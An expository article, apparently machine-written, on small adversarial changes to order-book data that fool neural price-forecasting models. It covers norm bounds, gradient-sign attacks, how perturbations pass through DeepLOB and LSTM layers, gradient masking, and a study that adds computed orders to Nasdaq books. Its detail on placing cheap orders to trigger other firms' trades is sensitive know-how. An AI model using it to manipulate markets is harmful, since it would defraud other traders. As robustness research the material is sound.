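# Small adversarial changes to order-book and price data in neural trading models

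## Order books, trading models and bounded perturbations

An adversarial perturbation is a change to a machine-learning model's input, usually a small one, chosen to make the model's output wrong or to produce a particular output. Researchers first studied these changes in image recognition, where altering pixel values too slightly for a person to notice can make a model mislabel an image. Many trading programs now use the same families of neural networks to forecast the next price move. Their inputs are the prices and orders on an exchange, which other traders produce. Most of the founding experiments on trading models date from 2020 to 2022, and their vocabulary comes partly from the study of markets and partly from work on images.

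### The limit order book

More than half of the world's financial markets match buyers with sellers through a limit order book, according to a survey by Gould, Porter and colleagues (2010), in *Limit order books*. The book is the exchange's list of buy and sell orders that are still waiting for a counterparty. It groups them by price. One price together with the total number of shares waiting there is a level, and traders count levels outward from the best price. A small book with three levels on each side might look like this:

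| Level | Buy price | Shares wanted | Sell price | Shares offered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $10.00 | 600 | $10.02 | 400 |
| 2 | $9.99 | 1,100 | $10.03 | 900 |
| 3 | $9.97 | 2,300 | $10.05 | 1,500 |

If the best buying price, or bid, is $10.00 and the best selling price, or ask, is $10.02, the spread is two cents and the mid-price is their average, $10.01. Most forecasting models predict the mid-price. Order sizes are whole numbers of shares, and prices move in fixed steps, or ticks. For US stocks at or above one dollar, the tick has long been one cent, as Katten's *SEC Revises Tick Size, Access Fees and Round Lot Definition* explains. The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) adopted a half-cent tick for some stocks in September 2024, but its *Order Granting Temporary Exemptive Relief* (2026) delayed compliance until November 2027.

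A limit order sets the worst price its owner will accept and waits in the book if no opposing order matches it. A market order trades immediately with the best waiting orders. Gould and colleagues point out that the two differ only in whether the order finds an immediate match, so a buy order priced at or above the ask acts as a market order even if its sender calls it a limit order.

Suppose a market order to buy 500 shares reaches the book above. It takes the 400 shares at $10.02 and 100 of the 900 at $10.03, for a total of $5,011. The ask rises to $10.03 and the mid-price rises to $10.015. If a trader instead placed a limit order to buy 100 shares at $10.01, it would become the new best bid and raise the mid-price by the same amount, but the trader would pay nothing until somebody sold to them. A limit order to buy 200 shares at $9.99 would not change the mid-price. It would only increase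 the second buy level from 1,100 shares to 1,300.

The waiting order with the best price trades first, and if prices are equal, the earliest order trades first. Order messages carry no names, and all participants can see them as soon as they arrive, according to *Painting the market* (2025), a paper on simulating order books with generative models. The book alone therefore doesn't show who placed an order for 200 shares at $9.99, or whether that trader wants it filled.

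### From market data to an order

*Taking Over the Stock Market* (Nehemya, Mathov and colleagues, 2021) divides a typical automated trading system into three stages. Data preparation turns market records into numbers on a common scale, a prediction model uses them to make a forecast, and an execution rule turns the forecast into an order.

Zhang, Zohren and Roberts (2018), in *DeepLOB*, prepare order-book data in a way that much later work has kept. They take the price and size of the ten best levels on each side of the book, which gives 40 numbers per snapshot, and stack the 100 most recent snapshots into one input of 4,000 numbers. In their London Stock Exchange data, where events came 0.192 seconds apart on average, an input covers about nineteen seconds. They then subtract from each number the mean of the previous five days and divide by the standard deviation of those days. If sizes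 averaged 2,000 shares with a standard deviation of 1,500, the 400 shares on offer at $10.02 would enter the model as (400 − 2,000) / 1,500, or about −1.07.

Other designs compress the data much further. In *Adversarial Attacks on Machine Learning Systems for High-Frequency Trading* (2021), Goldblum, Schwarzschild and colleagues reduce each snapshot to a single average price, weighted by size. Nehemya and colleagues compute 17 features from 25 minutes of prices and do not use the order book.

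The prediction model usually returns one of three classes: up, stationary or down. To label the training data, researchers take the average m of the next several mid-prices and compare it with the current mid-price p:

l = (m − p) / p

The label is "up" when l exceeds a threshold, "down" when it falls below the negative of that threshold, and "stationary" in between. With a threshold of 0.2 percent and a mid-price of $10.01, the average must rise to just above $10.03 for the label to be "up".

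A convolutional network computes its forecast by sliding small sets of weights, called filters, along the table of numbers. At each position, a filter computes a weighted sum of the few numbers under it, using the same weights each time. For example, a filter with weights −1, 0 and +1 that covers the size at one level over three snapshots turns 400, 500, 900 into +500 and a flat run into zero, so its output measures growth. Training sets the weights, and later layers combine the sums from earlier ones. Zhang and colleagues chose convolution partly for its smoothing effect. They note that more than 90 percent of orders end in cancellation and that practitioners find the levels far from the best price less useful.

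A recurrent network works through the snapshots in order and carries along a list of numbers, its state. At each step it computes a new state from the old state and the new snapshot,

hₜ = g(hₜ₋₁, xₜ),

and the final state yields the forecast. Plain recurrent networks are hard to train on long windows, because the training signal from early snapshots fades on its way back through the steps. The long short-term memory network, or LSTM, counters this with gates. These are multipliers between 0 and 1, computed afresh at every step, that set how much of the old state survives and how much of the new snapshot enters.

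DeepLOB combines the two designs, using convolutional layers to condense each stretch of the book and an LSTM to track the result over time. It is old for the field but is still used as a benchmark. In *TensorLOB*, Gu and Mandic (2026) compare their own model with it on FI-2010, a public set of ten days of order-book data for five Nordic stocks, and measure DeepLOB's accuracy at 80.4 percent for a horizon of ten events.

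An execution rule determines whether such a forecast leads to a trade. Goldblum and colleagues describe it as a firm's own set of buying and selling rules, which take account of transaction costs, delays and regulation. A rule might buy only when the predicted probability of a price rise is above 60 percent. A perturbation that lifts this probability from 30 to 55 percent would then change the predicted class but not trigger a trade. *Deep limit order book forecasting* (2025) tested current networks on Nasdaq stocks, with no attacker involved, and found that high forecasting power did not necessarily produce signals a trader could act on.

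### Perturbations and norms

Write x for the input, f(x) for the class that the model predicts, and δ for the perturbation, so that the model receives x + δ in place of x. The attacker wants f(x + δ) to be wrong while δ stays small, and "small" needs a measure. *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (2016) lists three that most of the literature uses. For the perturbation δ = (0.03, 0, −0.04, 0) they come out as follows:

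- The L0 norm counts the entries that change. Here it is 2.
- The L2 norm is the Euclidean length, √(0.03² + 0.04²) = 0.05.
- The L∞ norm ("L-infinity") is the largest single change, 0.04.

A norm bound caps the size of a perturbation, measured by a chosen norm, at a value ε (epsilon). An L0 bound lets the attacker make large changes to a few entries, whereas an L∞ bound allows small changes to all 4,000 at once.

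For the L∞ bound, Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, gave a one-line recipe, the fast gradient sign method:

δ = ε · sign(∇ₓ J(θ, x, y))

J is the loss, which grows as the model's output departs from the correct class y, and θ stands for the model's parameters. Each component of the gradient ∇ₓ J is the rate at which the loss changes as one entry of the input increases. The method keeps only the signs of these components and moves every entry by ε in the direction that increases the loss.

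Goodfellow and colleagues attribute the method's power to many small changes adding up. In a linear model with n inputs and weights of average magnitude m, the perturbation shifts the output by εmn. With n = 4,000 and ε = 0.05, the total shift is 200m, although an input of average weight contributes only 0.05m. They argue that common neural networks, though not linear, behave linearly enough to be vulnerable to the same effect.

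One step of full length can overshoot where the loss curves. The iterated form takes shorter steps of length α and recomputes the gradient after each one:

xᵢ₊₁ = Π(xᵢ + α · sign(∇ₓ J(θ, xᵢ, y)))

The projection Π moves any point that has left the permitted region to the nearest point inside it. With ε = 0.05 and α = 0.02, three steps in the same direction would put an entry 0.06 from its starting value, and Π brings it back to 0.05. In *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017) started this procedure from up to 100,000 random points around the same image and kept reaching nearly the same loss. They conjecture that no attack relying on gradients alone will find inputs with a much higher loss. Their evidence comes from images of digits and small objects, so whether it carries over to financial data has to be tested.

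Both formulas require the gradient, and therefore the model's parameters. An attack that uses these parameters is called white-box. In the black-box setting, where the attacker lacks them, a common method is to train a substitute model on similar data, compute the perturbation on it and try that perturbation on the target. If the perturbation also works on the target, it is said to transfer. Goodfellow and colleagues describe transfer as frequent among image classifiers, even across different architectures and training sets.

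A targeted attack tries to make the model predict a particular class. The attacker computes the loss for that class and changes the input in the direction that lowers it. The direction of the error matters in trading, since someone who wants programs to buy gains nothing from a model that wrongly predicts a fall. Nehemya and colleagues note that the attacker, unlike most image attackers, does not know the correct answer, because the price has not yet moved. The current snapshot is also out of date by the time a perturbation for it is ready. They therefore compute a universal perturbation, a single fixed δ that works on many inputs, including ones the attacker has never seen. Goldblum and colleagues also use universal perturbations, because the attacker cannot know the future of the market.

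The finance literature uses these categories with little change. In *When AI Meets Wall Street*, a survey of attacks on financial AI, Zeng, Zhao and colleagues (2026) distinguish single-step, iterative and transfer attacks on deployed models. They criticize general work on adversarial machine learning for leaving out the constraints on what an attacker in a market can do.

### What a norm bound means in an order book

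For images, ε is a proxy for how visible a change is. Mądry and colleagues choose the permitted region to capture perceptual similarity, and the attacker faces almost no other restriction. Any array of whole numbers from 0 to 255 is an image, so the attacker only needs to clip out-of-range pixel values, as *Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning* (2019) describes. Order-book data restricts the attacker more, because most arrays of 4,000 numbers are not valid order books.

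If sizes have a standard deviation of 1,500 shares, a bound of ε = 0.05 in normalised units allows a change of 0.05 × 1,500 = 75 shares. An order for 75 shares is ordinary, but how much it stands out depends on the price level where it is placed. It would add 19 percent to the 400 shares at $10.02 in the example book and 3 percent to the 2,300 at $9.97, and the same ε allows both changes.

If prices have a standard deviation of $0.40, a bound of ε = 0.01 on standardized prices allows a change of 0.01 × $0.40 = $0.004. That is less than a one-cent tick, and less than the half-cent tick due in 2027. Two real quotes cannot differ by that amount, and rounding to the nearest tick removes the change. An experiment in which such perturbations fool a model shows that the model is sensitive to them, but a trader could not produce them by moving a quoted price.

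A looser bound can break a different rule, that the bid must stay below the ask. At ε = 0.025, each price may move by a full cent. If the bid in the example book rises by one cent and the ask falls by one cent, both stand at $10.01. The orders at that price would trade with each other immediately, so the book could not persist. Yet its L∞ distance from the original is the same as that of a book in which both prices have risen by a cent, which is a common change.

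Perturbations must also be consistent over time. An order that enters the book remains in later snapshots until it trades or its owner cancels it, and two consecutive inputs share 99 of their 100 snapshots. The gradient sign method changes each entry independently, so it may add 75 shares to a level in one snapshot, remove them in the next and add them again in the third, a fraction of a second later.

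Order-book prices move in ticks and sizes in whole shares, but data preparation can turn them into inputs that change in finer steps. In the example book, the size-weighted average of all six prices is about $10.0044. An order to buy 75 more shares at $9.97 lowers it by roughly four hundredths of a cent. A model that takes this average as input, as the models of Goldblum and colleagues do, can therefore receive changes far smaller than a tick from legitimate orders.

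Layout can have the opposite effect, so that a small change in orders produces a large change in the norm. Wu, Mahfouz and colleagues (2021), in *Towards Robust Representations of Limit Orders Books for Deep Learning Models*, construct a book in which adding four one-share orders at empty prices changes the usual list of prices and sizes by nearly 400 in the L1 norm, the sum of all absolute changes. The new orders open new price levels, which shifts the old ones to other positions in the list. A tight norm bound would rule out this attack, although four shares cost next to nothing. Norms remain convenient for comparing models under equal conditions, but some order-book experiments measure the attack in shares or dollars instead.

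### Altering the feed or placing orders

These constraints bind some attackers more than others. Nehemya and colleagues consider someone who alters the data on its way to the trading program. An intruder may intercept the feed of a single program, a dishonest broker may send false prices to customers, or a hacked broker may pass them on unknowingly. In all three cases, the exchange's own records stay correct. The attacker can raise or lower any entry, and different victims can receive different data. In practice, the attacker must avoid filters that discard abnormal values and the attention of regulators, so the researchers keep the L2 norm of the perturbation small to make it look like a normal fluctuation. Whatever the norm, a simple check would still catch prices that are not multiples of the tick size or a bid above the ask.

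Goldblum and colleagues study an attacker who places orders on the exchange without breaking into any system. The orders appear in the public book, which the victim's model reads. Every change must therefore be a whole number of shares at a valid price, and it reaches all participants, including those the attacker did not want to influence. The attacker can add shares to a price level but cannot cancel other traders' orders, so the only way to shrink a level made up of those orders is to trade against them, which costs money. Many of the changes that the gradient sign method produces are therefore unavailable or expensive. In the example book, using the full ε of 0.05 to add 75 shares at each of twenty levels would take orders for 1,500 shares, worth about $15,000, and some of them might trade before the attacker could cancel them.

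*Learning the Spoofability of Limit Order Books With Interpretable Probabilistic Neural Networks* (2025) uses a neural network to estimate how one additional limit order would shift the predicted price move in cryptocurrency markets, and finds that the order can affect the forecast even if it is not at the best price. A trading firm could catch a falsified price by checking its feed against a second source, but such an order would appear in both because it is a real entry in the book.

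## How a small input change passes through convolutional and recurrent layers

A network's weights are fixed after training, so anyone who knows them can calculate how far a given change to the order book moves the forecast. DeepLOB is a convenient example because its convolutional layers feed an LSTM.

### The layers of DeepLOB

Zhang and colleagues list the 40 numbers of each snapshot level by level: ask price, ask size, bid price and bid size at the best level, then the same four numbers at the second level, and so on to the tenth. The layers condense them as follows:

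| Stage | What one filter or unit covers | Grid after the stage |
|---|---|---|
| Input | | 100 × 40 |
| First convolution | price and size of one level on one side | 100 × 20 |
| Second convolution | both sides of one level | 100 × 10 |
| Third convolution | all ten levels | 100 × 1 |
| Inception module | 3 or 5 neighboring snapshots | 100 × 1 |
| LSTM with 64 units | all 100 snapshots in order | 64 numbers |
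| Output | the 64 numbers | 3 probabilities |

Each convolutional stage applies several filters in parallel, so each position in the grid holds several numbers. The first filters advance two entries at a time. If they advanced one at a time, the same weights would apply first to a price and its size, then to that size and the next level's price, and these two pairs behave quite differently.

Zhang and colleagues compare the second stage's output to the micro-price, an average of the two best prices that leans toward the side with fewer shares waiting. In the example book, with 600 shares wanted at $10.00 and 400 offered at $10.02, the micro-price is $10.0120. Adding 75 shares to the best ask lowers it to about $10.0112 but leaves the mid-price at $10.01. Filters with fixed weights can only approximate the micro-price, because its formula multiplies prices by a ratio of sizes. Even so, a waiting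 order can change what the later layers receive without changing any price.

The Inception module runs filters of different lengths in parallel, much as a trader might compare a fast and a slow moving average. Zhang and colleagues chose the LSTM partly to limit the number of parameters. An ordinary fully connected layer of 64 units would have needed more than 630,000, compared with about 60,000 with the LSTM.

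The model's reported accuracy on FI-2010 was 84.5 percent at a horizon of ten events. It was also trained on six months of data for five London stocks and tested on a later three months, where its accuracy was 70.2 percent at 20 events and 61.5 percent at 100. On five other London stocks, absent from the training data, its accuracy was 68.6 percent at 20 events and 61.5 percent at 100.

Newer designs have since outperformed DeepLOB. Hedges (2026), in *The Inference-Compute Frontier for Limit Order Book Prediction*, compares a new model with the best published scores on FI-2010, which come from an attention network and a stack of fully connected layers. Schaurecker, Strand and colleagues (2026), in *Event History Over Scale*, retrained DeepLOB alongside seven newer or smaller models on order books for Apple, Bank of America and European electricity. DeepLOB came last or next to last in all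 twelve combinations of market and horizon, though often by a small margin. At the shortest horizon for Apple, its macro-F1 (a score that weights the three classes equally) was 0.641, compared with 0.667 for the best model.

Some of the gap may come from retraining DeepLOB. At a horizon of 20 events on FI-2010, Gu and Mandic measure 64.1 percent for DeepLOB and 74.0 percent for their own model. Zhang and colleagues had reported 74.9 percent for DeepLOB on the same three test days. The first-order calculation below applies to any model with a usable gradient, including the newer ones. Only the later arithmetic on gates is specific to LSTMs.

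### The first-order effect of a bounded change

Let p be the predicted probability of a price rise and let F(x) be its log-odds, ln(p / (1 − p)), for the input x. Write gᵢ for the rate at which F changes with entry i. For a small perturbation δ,

F(x + δ) ≈ F(x) + g₁δ₁ + g₂δ₂ + … + gₙδₙ

Under an L∞ bound, each δᵢ lies between −ε and ε, so no term can exceed ε|gᵢ|. All the terms reach this limit together when δᵢ = ε · sign(gᵢ). The largest possible change is therefore

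ε(|g₁| + |g₂| + … + |gₙ|) = ε‖g‖₁

or ε times the L1 norm of the gradient. For a linear model, this is the sum that Goodfellow and colleagues described. For other models it holds approximately, as long as ε is small enough that the gradient hardly changes along the way.

With 4,000 inputs, a mean absolute gradient of 0.05 and ε = 0.01, an adversarial perturbation can move F, the log-odds of a rise, by 4,000 × 0.05 × 0.01 = 2.0. These are round numbers for illustration, not measurements of DeepLOB. An increase of 2.0 raises the predicted probability of a rise from 30 to 76 percent, so an execution rule that buys above 60 percent sends an order.

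If every entry instead changes by 0.01 with a randomly chosen sign, most of the terms cancel. If all the gradients have equal magnitude, the typical size of the sum is √4,000 × 0.05 × 0.01, or about 0.03, which moves the probability from 30 percent by less than one percentage point. The two perturbations have the same size under every norm, yet the chosen perturbation has 63 times the effect of the random one. A developer who tests a model by adding random noise to its inputs can therefore find it stable but learn almost nothing about how it responds to chosen perturbations.

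The factor of 63 depends on the gradient being spread evenly. If only 40 entries matter and each has a gradient of 5, the L1 norm is still 200. The chosen perturbation still moves F by 2.0, but random signs now move it by about 0.3. This model is as easy to fool as one with an evenly spread gradient, but it would look less stable in a noise test.

Market rules also reduce the largest possible shift of 2.0. An attacker who can only add shares to existing levels cannot change the 2,000 price entries or lower any of the 2,000 sizes. If half of the size gradients are positive, 1,000 usable entries remain and the largest shift is 0.5. The probability then rises from 30 to 41 percent, which is too little to trigger the purchase.

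Model builders also want to know which entries have large gradients. Zhang and colleagues wanted grounds for trusting DeepLOB's forecasts, so they looked for the parts of the order book it relied on, which is much the same information an attacker would need. They used LIME, which varies an input locally and fits a simple, readable model to the resulting predictions.

### Convolution: shared filters and their gain

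The gradient of the whole network is a product of effects in the separate layers, so it helps to follow a change through them one at a time. A filter that slides along time computes

yₜ = w₀xₜ + w₁xₜ₋₁ + … + wₘxₜ₋ₘ

If no input changes by more than ε, the output changes by at most ε(|w₀| + … + |wₘ|), which is ε times the filter's L1 norm. How close a perturbation gets to this limit depends on its pattern over time. A filter that averages four snapshots has four weights of 0.25 and an L1 norm of 1. It passes on a steady shift of ε in full, cancels a shift that alternates between +ε and −ε, and typically halves a shift of size ε whose sign is random at each snapshot. The filter with weights −1, 0 and +1 from the first section has an L1 norm of 2. It cancels a steady shift, but if the shift goes from −ε at the first snapshot to +ε at the third, the output changes by 2ε.

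Smoothing therefore protects a model against random noise but not against a small change that persists. Zhang and colleagues justify smoothing partly with an estimate that levels beyond the best bid and ask may contribute as little as 20 percent to price discovery. But a filter that averages over ten levels also adds up ten small changes if they are all in the same direction.

The other operations in DeepLOB's convolutional part do not enlarge a change. After each convolution, the network leaves positive numbers as they are and multiplies negative ones by 0.01. The Inception module also has a pooling step that keeps the largest of several neighboring values, and this maximum cannot change by more than the value that changed most.

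Multiplying the L1 norms of successive layers gives an upper limit on the gain of the whole stack, though usually a loose one. For example, if a filter with weights ½ and ½ is followed by one with weights 1 and −1, their norms are 1 and 2, so the product allows a gain of 2. Together they act as a single filter with weights ½, 0 and −½, which has a gain of only 1. The product is too high because the first filter removes the perturbation that the second would amplify most.

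In DeepLOB, a new order for 75 shares at the best ask raises one entry of the snapshot by 0.05 if volumes are scaled by a standard deviation of 1,500 shares. If the weights along one path through the three convolutional stages are 0.8, 0.5 and 0.6, the change at the end of that path is 0.05 × 0.8 × 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.012. Other filters provide other paths, and their contributions can add up or cancel. An order at a previously empty price changes more entries because it also shifts the deeper levels, as in the example by Wu and colleagues.

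The receptive field of a number inside the network is the part of the input that can affect it. After the third stage, this field includes all 40 numbers of a snapshot. Filters along time then extend it across snapshots. One filter of length four covers four snapshots, two in succession cover seven, and a further filter of length five brings the total to eleven. By the time the data reach the LSTM, an altered snapshot has therefore affected a small group of neighboring positions.

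A convolutional filter uses the same weights at every position, so it responds the same way to a pattern, such as an imbalance between buyers and sellers, whenever it occurs. Zhang and colleagues count this as a strength of convolution. It also makes it more plausible that one fixed perturbation could work on many inputs.

### Recurrent layers and the LSTM's gates

In a plain recurrent network, a change made at step s reaches the final step T through every state in between. Let Jₜ be the Jacobian at step t, the matrix of rates at which the new state changes with the old one. To first order,

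Δh_T ≈ J_T · J_T₋₁ · … · Jₛ₊₁ · Δhₛ

If the state is a single number, the Jacobian at each step is a factor that multiplies the change. If that factor is 0.9 at every step, less than 0.003 percent of the change remains after 100 steps. If it is 1.05, the change grows by a factor of about 130 over the same 100 steps, unless the network's activation function limits the growth first.

The factors that shrink an early perturbation as it moves forward through a plain recurrent network also shrink the training signal as it moves backward, so the network learns little from early snapshots. Any network that can learn from a snapshot 100 steps back can also be attacked through that snapshot, so the LSTM's better memory gives an attacker more time steps to perturb.

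An LSTM unit stores a number c, its cell state, and updates it at each step:

cₜ = fₜ · cₜ₋₁ + iₜ · c̃ₜ

hₜ = oₜ · tanh(cₜ)

Here c̃ₜ is a candidate value computed from the new input and the previous output. Of the gates, f is the forget gate, i the input gate and o the output gate, which sets how much of the result the unit passes on. If the gates stay the same, a change to the cell state shrinks by the factor f at each step. The value of f matters enormously over a window of 100 snapshots:

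| Forget gate | Share of a single change left after 50 steps | After 100 steps | Total from a change of 1 entering at each of 100 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 7.7% | 0.6% | 19.9 |
| 0.99 | 60.5% | 37% | 63.4 |

The last column is the sum 1 + f + f² + … + f⁹⁹, which gives the accumulated effect of a persistent change, such as an order that stays in the book and appears in every snapshot. With a forget gate of 0.95, the effect of a single altered snapshot soon fades, but a persistent change builds up to about twenty times its per-snapshot size. If the change switched sign at every snapshot, the total would be only about 0.5 times that size. A waiting order can therefore affect the cell more than the erratic changes that a sign-based attack may call for.

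Two things complicate the table. The tanh function keeps the unit's output between −1 and 1, so the effect on the forecast levels off as the cell state grows. The gates also depend on the input. A perturbation that raised a forget gate from 0.95 to 0.96 throughout the window would almost triple the share of an old value that survives 100 steps, from 0.6 to 1.7 percent, including values from the genuine market history stored in the cell. All these figures are calculated from assumed gate values. Goldblum and colleagues measured an LSTM's response to orders added to Nasdaq order-book data.

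### Error growth in state space models

Some newer forecasters replace the gates with a linear update that multiplies the state by the same matrix A at every step. The product of Jacobians is then a power of A, which makes exact results possible. *Adversarial Robustness of Deep State Space Models for Forecasting* (Anand and Pappas, 2026) analyzes one such state space model, Spacetime. Its encoder processes the past values, and its decoder produces the forecast by feeding its own predictions back in.

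In a simplified linear version with one layer in each part, the forecast is y = Hu, where u is the vector of past values and H is a fixed matrix. The worst perturbation of Euclidean length 1 changes the forecast by exactly the largest singular value of H, which is the greatest factor by which H can stretch a vector. Anand and Pappas relate this value to the spectral radius of the matrices in each part of the model, meaning their long-run growth factor per step. If the spectral radius exceeds 1 in the encoder, or in the decoder without its feedback, their bound on the error can grow exponentially with the length of the input window. If it exceeds 1 in the decoder with feedback, the bound grows exponentially with the forecast horizon. In an LSTM, the forget gate is always below 1, so a perturbation cannot grow exponentially along the direct path through the cell state, though it still can along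 paths through the other gates.

In tests with linear models trained on a noisy sine wave, the error under attack rose with the window length and with the horizon, as predicted. These results give the predictions only limited support. In the window-length experiment, the encoder's spectral radius was between 0.87 and 0.93, so an unstable encoder cannot explain the growth in error. A longer window also gives the attacker more values to alter, which may account for part of the growth. A third prediction concerned the size of the decoder's state. The bound grows with the square root of that size, but tripling it from 2 to 6 raised the measured error only from 4.04 to 4.11.

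Anand and Pappas also attacked the full model using time series of electricity use, road traffic, river flow and births. None of their data is financial.

### Gradient masking

The calculations so far assume that the gradient is a good guide to how the model behaves near a given input, but gates can break this assumption. A gate's value is σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ᶻ), where z is a weighted sum of its inputs, and its slope is σ(z)(1 − σ(z)). The slope is 0.25 at z = 0 and about 0.0003 at z = 8. At z = 18 the gate is saturated, meaning that single-precision arithmetic rounds its value to exactly 1 and its slope to exactly 0.

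Suppose that an input affects the forecast only through such a gate, and that perturbations within the norm bound can lower z by as much as 20, from 18 to −2. The gate would then fall from 1 to 0.12, which could change the forecast completely. But the gradient sign method starts from a gradient of zero, and the sign of zero is zero, so it leaves the input unchanged. The attack fails and the model appears robust. This is called gradient masking, which means that the gradient is uninformative even though harmful perturbations exist.

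The same thing can happen at the output. Multiplying a classifier's three final scores by 100 doesn't change the class it predicts for any input, but it pushes the probabilities so close to 0 and 1 that the gradient of the loss nearly vanishes wherever the prediction is correct. A loss-based attack may then fail on the rescaled model and succeed on the original, even though both models make the same mistakes on the same perturbed inputs.

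One way to check for masking is to try attacks that do not use the model's gradient. If they do more damage than a gradient-based attack, the gradient-based result understates the danger. Anand and Pappas tested a gradient-free attack that rescales the whole input by an amount calculated to keep the forecast error just below a detector's alarm threshold. On the births series, it led to a mean absolute error of 922, compared with 380 for a gradient attack with small steps. The small steps may explain the whole gap, so the gap doesn't prove masking, but the gradient attack alone would have made the model look far more robust than it was.

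### One altered snapshot, many inputs

DeepLOB's input always covers the latest 100 snapshots, so each snapshot appears in 100 successive inputs, first as the newest entry and finally as the oldest. In an LSTM with a forget gate of 0.95, a change to one snapshot has its full effect on the first of the 100 forecasts, about 8 percent of that effect fifty snapshots later, and almost none by the last.

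Standard attacks compute a separate perturbation for each input, so the first-order formula may raise the size at one level of a snapshot in one window and lower that same size in the next. Su, Bao and Zhang (2026), in *Temporally Unified Adversarial Perturbations for Time Series Forecasting*, point out that a recorded value cannot differ between windows, and require one perturbation per timestamp, shared by every input that contains it. They add up the timestamp's gradients from all those windows and use the sign of the sum. If three windows give a value gradients of +0.3, −0.1 and +0.1, separate attacks would raise it in the first and third windows and lower it in the second. The unified perturbation raises it in all three, which slightly helps the model in the second window.

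Attacks do much less damage when they must change a value the same way in every overlapping window. Su and colleagues attacked a convolutional network that forecasts road traffic, changing each value by up to 10 percent. Seven of eight standard methods raised the squared error by 60 to 105 percent when they could alter each window separately. The unified perturbation, which keeps the changes consistent across windows, raised it by 15 percent. When the researchers made the standard methods consistent by picking one of the conflicting values at random, the increase in error from the fast gradient sign method fell from 86 percent to 4 percent. Published attacks that ignore the overlap may therefore greatly overstate what an attacker could do to a real data stream.

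Consistent perturbations still raised the squared error on electricity consumption by 24 percent for the convolutional network and 15 percent for a recurrent network. The best of the standard methods, once made consistent, raised it by 8 to 9 percent for either network. Su and colleagues also found that, on data from electricity transformers, the recurrent network's error under attack fell as they lengthened its input window from 48 to 120 steps. Anand and Pappas found the opposite on their sine wave. The results need not conflict, since a longer window can improve the forecast before any attack but also give the attacker more to alter, and either effect may be larger.

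Su and colleagues used no financial data, and their method would not work in a live market without changes. Before choosing the first change, the attacker would have to know future inputs, because some of the windows that contain a given timestamp extend 95 steps beyond it, and the values to be forecast, because they are needed to compute the loss. The experiments show what a consistent perturbation can do to a recorded series. A live attacker would know less and would probably do worse.

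Data preparation also affects whether an altered size keeps the same value across windows. With the five-day standardization that Zhang and colleagues use, the value is the same in every window of a day. Gu and Mandic's model rescales each input by that input's own statistics, so a single altered size takes a slightly different value in each window and also shifts the other entries.

A real order that stays at one level throughout the window changes every snapshot by the same amount, so the attacker can't choose each snapshot's change separately. In the first-order formula, the order contributes ε times the plain sum of that level's gradients over time, whereas the L∞ bound allowed ε times the sum of their absolute values. The two are equal in size if the 100 gradients share a sign, but if the signs are random, the plain sum is typically ten times the size of one gradient instead of a hundred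 times. How far an order can move the forecast therefore depends on whether the model responds to that level in the same direction from one snapshot to the next.

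## Computed orders added to a Nasdaq order book

Goldblum and colleagues measured how far ordinary orders can move a forecast. They added buy and sell orders to recorded Nasdaq order books at the ten best prices on each side and changed nothing else. Their study first appeared in February 2020, and the final version came out in October 2021.

### One average price per snapshot

The data cover Ford, General Electric and Nvidia in September and October 2019. The researchers wanted well-known stocks whose prices moved a lot relative to the thickness of their order books. For each stock they took one month of snapshots, spaced a hundredth of a second apart, and kept only the first hour of each trading day, which is the busiest. They used sixteen days for training and the last four for testing.

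They reduce each snapshot to its size-weighted average price:

A = (p₁s₁ + p₂s₂ + … + p₂₀s₂₀) / (s₁ + s₂ + … + s₂₀)

Here p and s are the price and the number of shares at each of the twenty levels, ten for buying and ten for selling. If someone adds q shares at price p to a book that holds S shares, the average moves by

q(p − A) / (S + q)

The effect of an order therefore grows with the distance between its price and the average. The three-level example book holds 6,800 shares and has an average of $10.0044. Adding 75 shares for sale at the best ask of $10.02 raises the average by 0.017 cents, while adding them at $10.05 raises it by 0.050 cents. An added buy order normally lowers the average because its price is below it, even though traders usually take extra buying interest as a sign that the price will rise. The average always stays between the lowest and highest of the twenty prices,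 however many shares the attacker adds.

The model's input is one minute of data, which gives 60 × 100 = 6,000 averages. The model predicts whether the average will rise, fall or stay roughly level over the next ten seconds. The researchers set the thresholds so that a third of the training examples fall in the "roughly level" class. Because the label comes from the same average, it can change when shares enter or leave the book even if no price moves, so a trader may not be able to profit from a correct forecast.

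For each stock, Goldblum and colleagues trained a linear classifier, a multilayer network with four fully connected hidden layers of 8,000 units each (about 240 million weights), and an LSTM with three layers of 100 units. Test accuracy ranged from 34.2 to 37.1 percent, compared with 33.3 percent for random guessing. They describe the models as a simple testbed, not as rivals to what trading firms use, and note that even profitable models usually beat random guessing by only a few percentage points.

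Some of these models may not beat chance. The reported standard error of 0.5 points is based on 10,000 one-minute samples, but the four test days supply only four hours of data, so the samples overlap heavily. Those four hours contain 1,440 separate ten-second outcomes. With that many independent observations, the standard error would be about 1.2 points, and the linear model for Ford, at 34.66 percent, would be about one standard error above chance.

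### Orders that stay in the simulated book

Because orders persist in the book, the researchers could not alter each snapshot separately. They wrote a function that carries every added order forward in time. An added order's shares appear in each later snapshot that includes the order's price, until the recorded data show a trade at that price. The simulation then treats the whole order as executed and removes it. Some commercial software for testing trading strategies uses the same assumption.

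Suppose the attacker adds 75 shares to the third buy level of the example book, at $9.97, ten seconds into the minute. If the buyers at $10.00 then withdraw, $9.97 becomes the second level, and the 75 shares move up with it. If a single share trades at $9.97 thirty seconds later, the simulation removes all 75. On the exchange, the 2,300 shares already waiting at $9.97 would trade first, so the attacker's order would probably last longer.

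Every step from the added orders to the forecast is differentiable, so the attacker can compute the gradient of the loss with respect to the size of each order. The first attack uses these gradients to raise the loss for the correct class step by step. It rounds fractional orders to whole shares, nearly always upward, and stops once the model's prediction is wrong or the orders exceed a budget of $100,000.

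### Capital, cost and relative size

The budget limits capital, which Goldblum and colleagues define as the total dollar value of the orders in the perturbation. An order for 75 shares at $9.97 requires $747.75. The attacker must have this money available but need not spend it.

The attack's cost is the attacker's net loss over the minute, including the value of any shares bought. It is zero if the order never executes. If the 75 shares execute at $9.97 and are worth $9.95 each at the end, the cost is $1.50. For every stock and model, the average cost was below one dollar, because trades are rare on this timescale and prices rise about as often as they fall. A limit on cost would therefore hardly have restrained the attack. These averages exclude transaction fees and depend on the assumption that an added order executes only when the recorded market traded at that price.

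Relative size is the number of added shares as a percentage of all shares in the book during the minute. It therefore depends on how long an order stays in the book. In the example book, 75 shares are about 1.1 percent if they stay for the whole minute and about 0.11 percent if they stay for six seconds.

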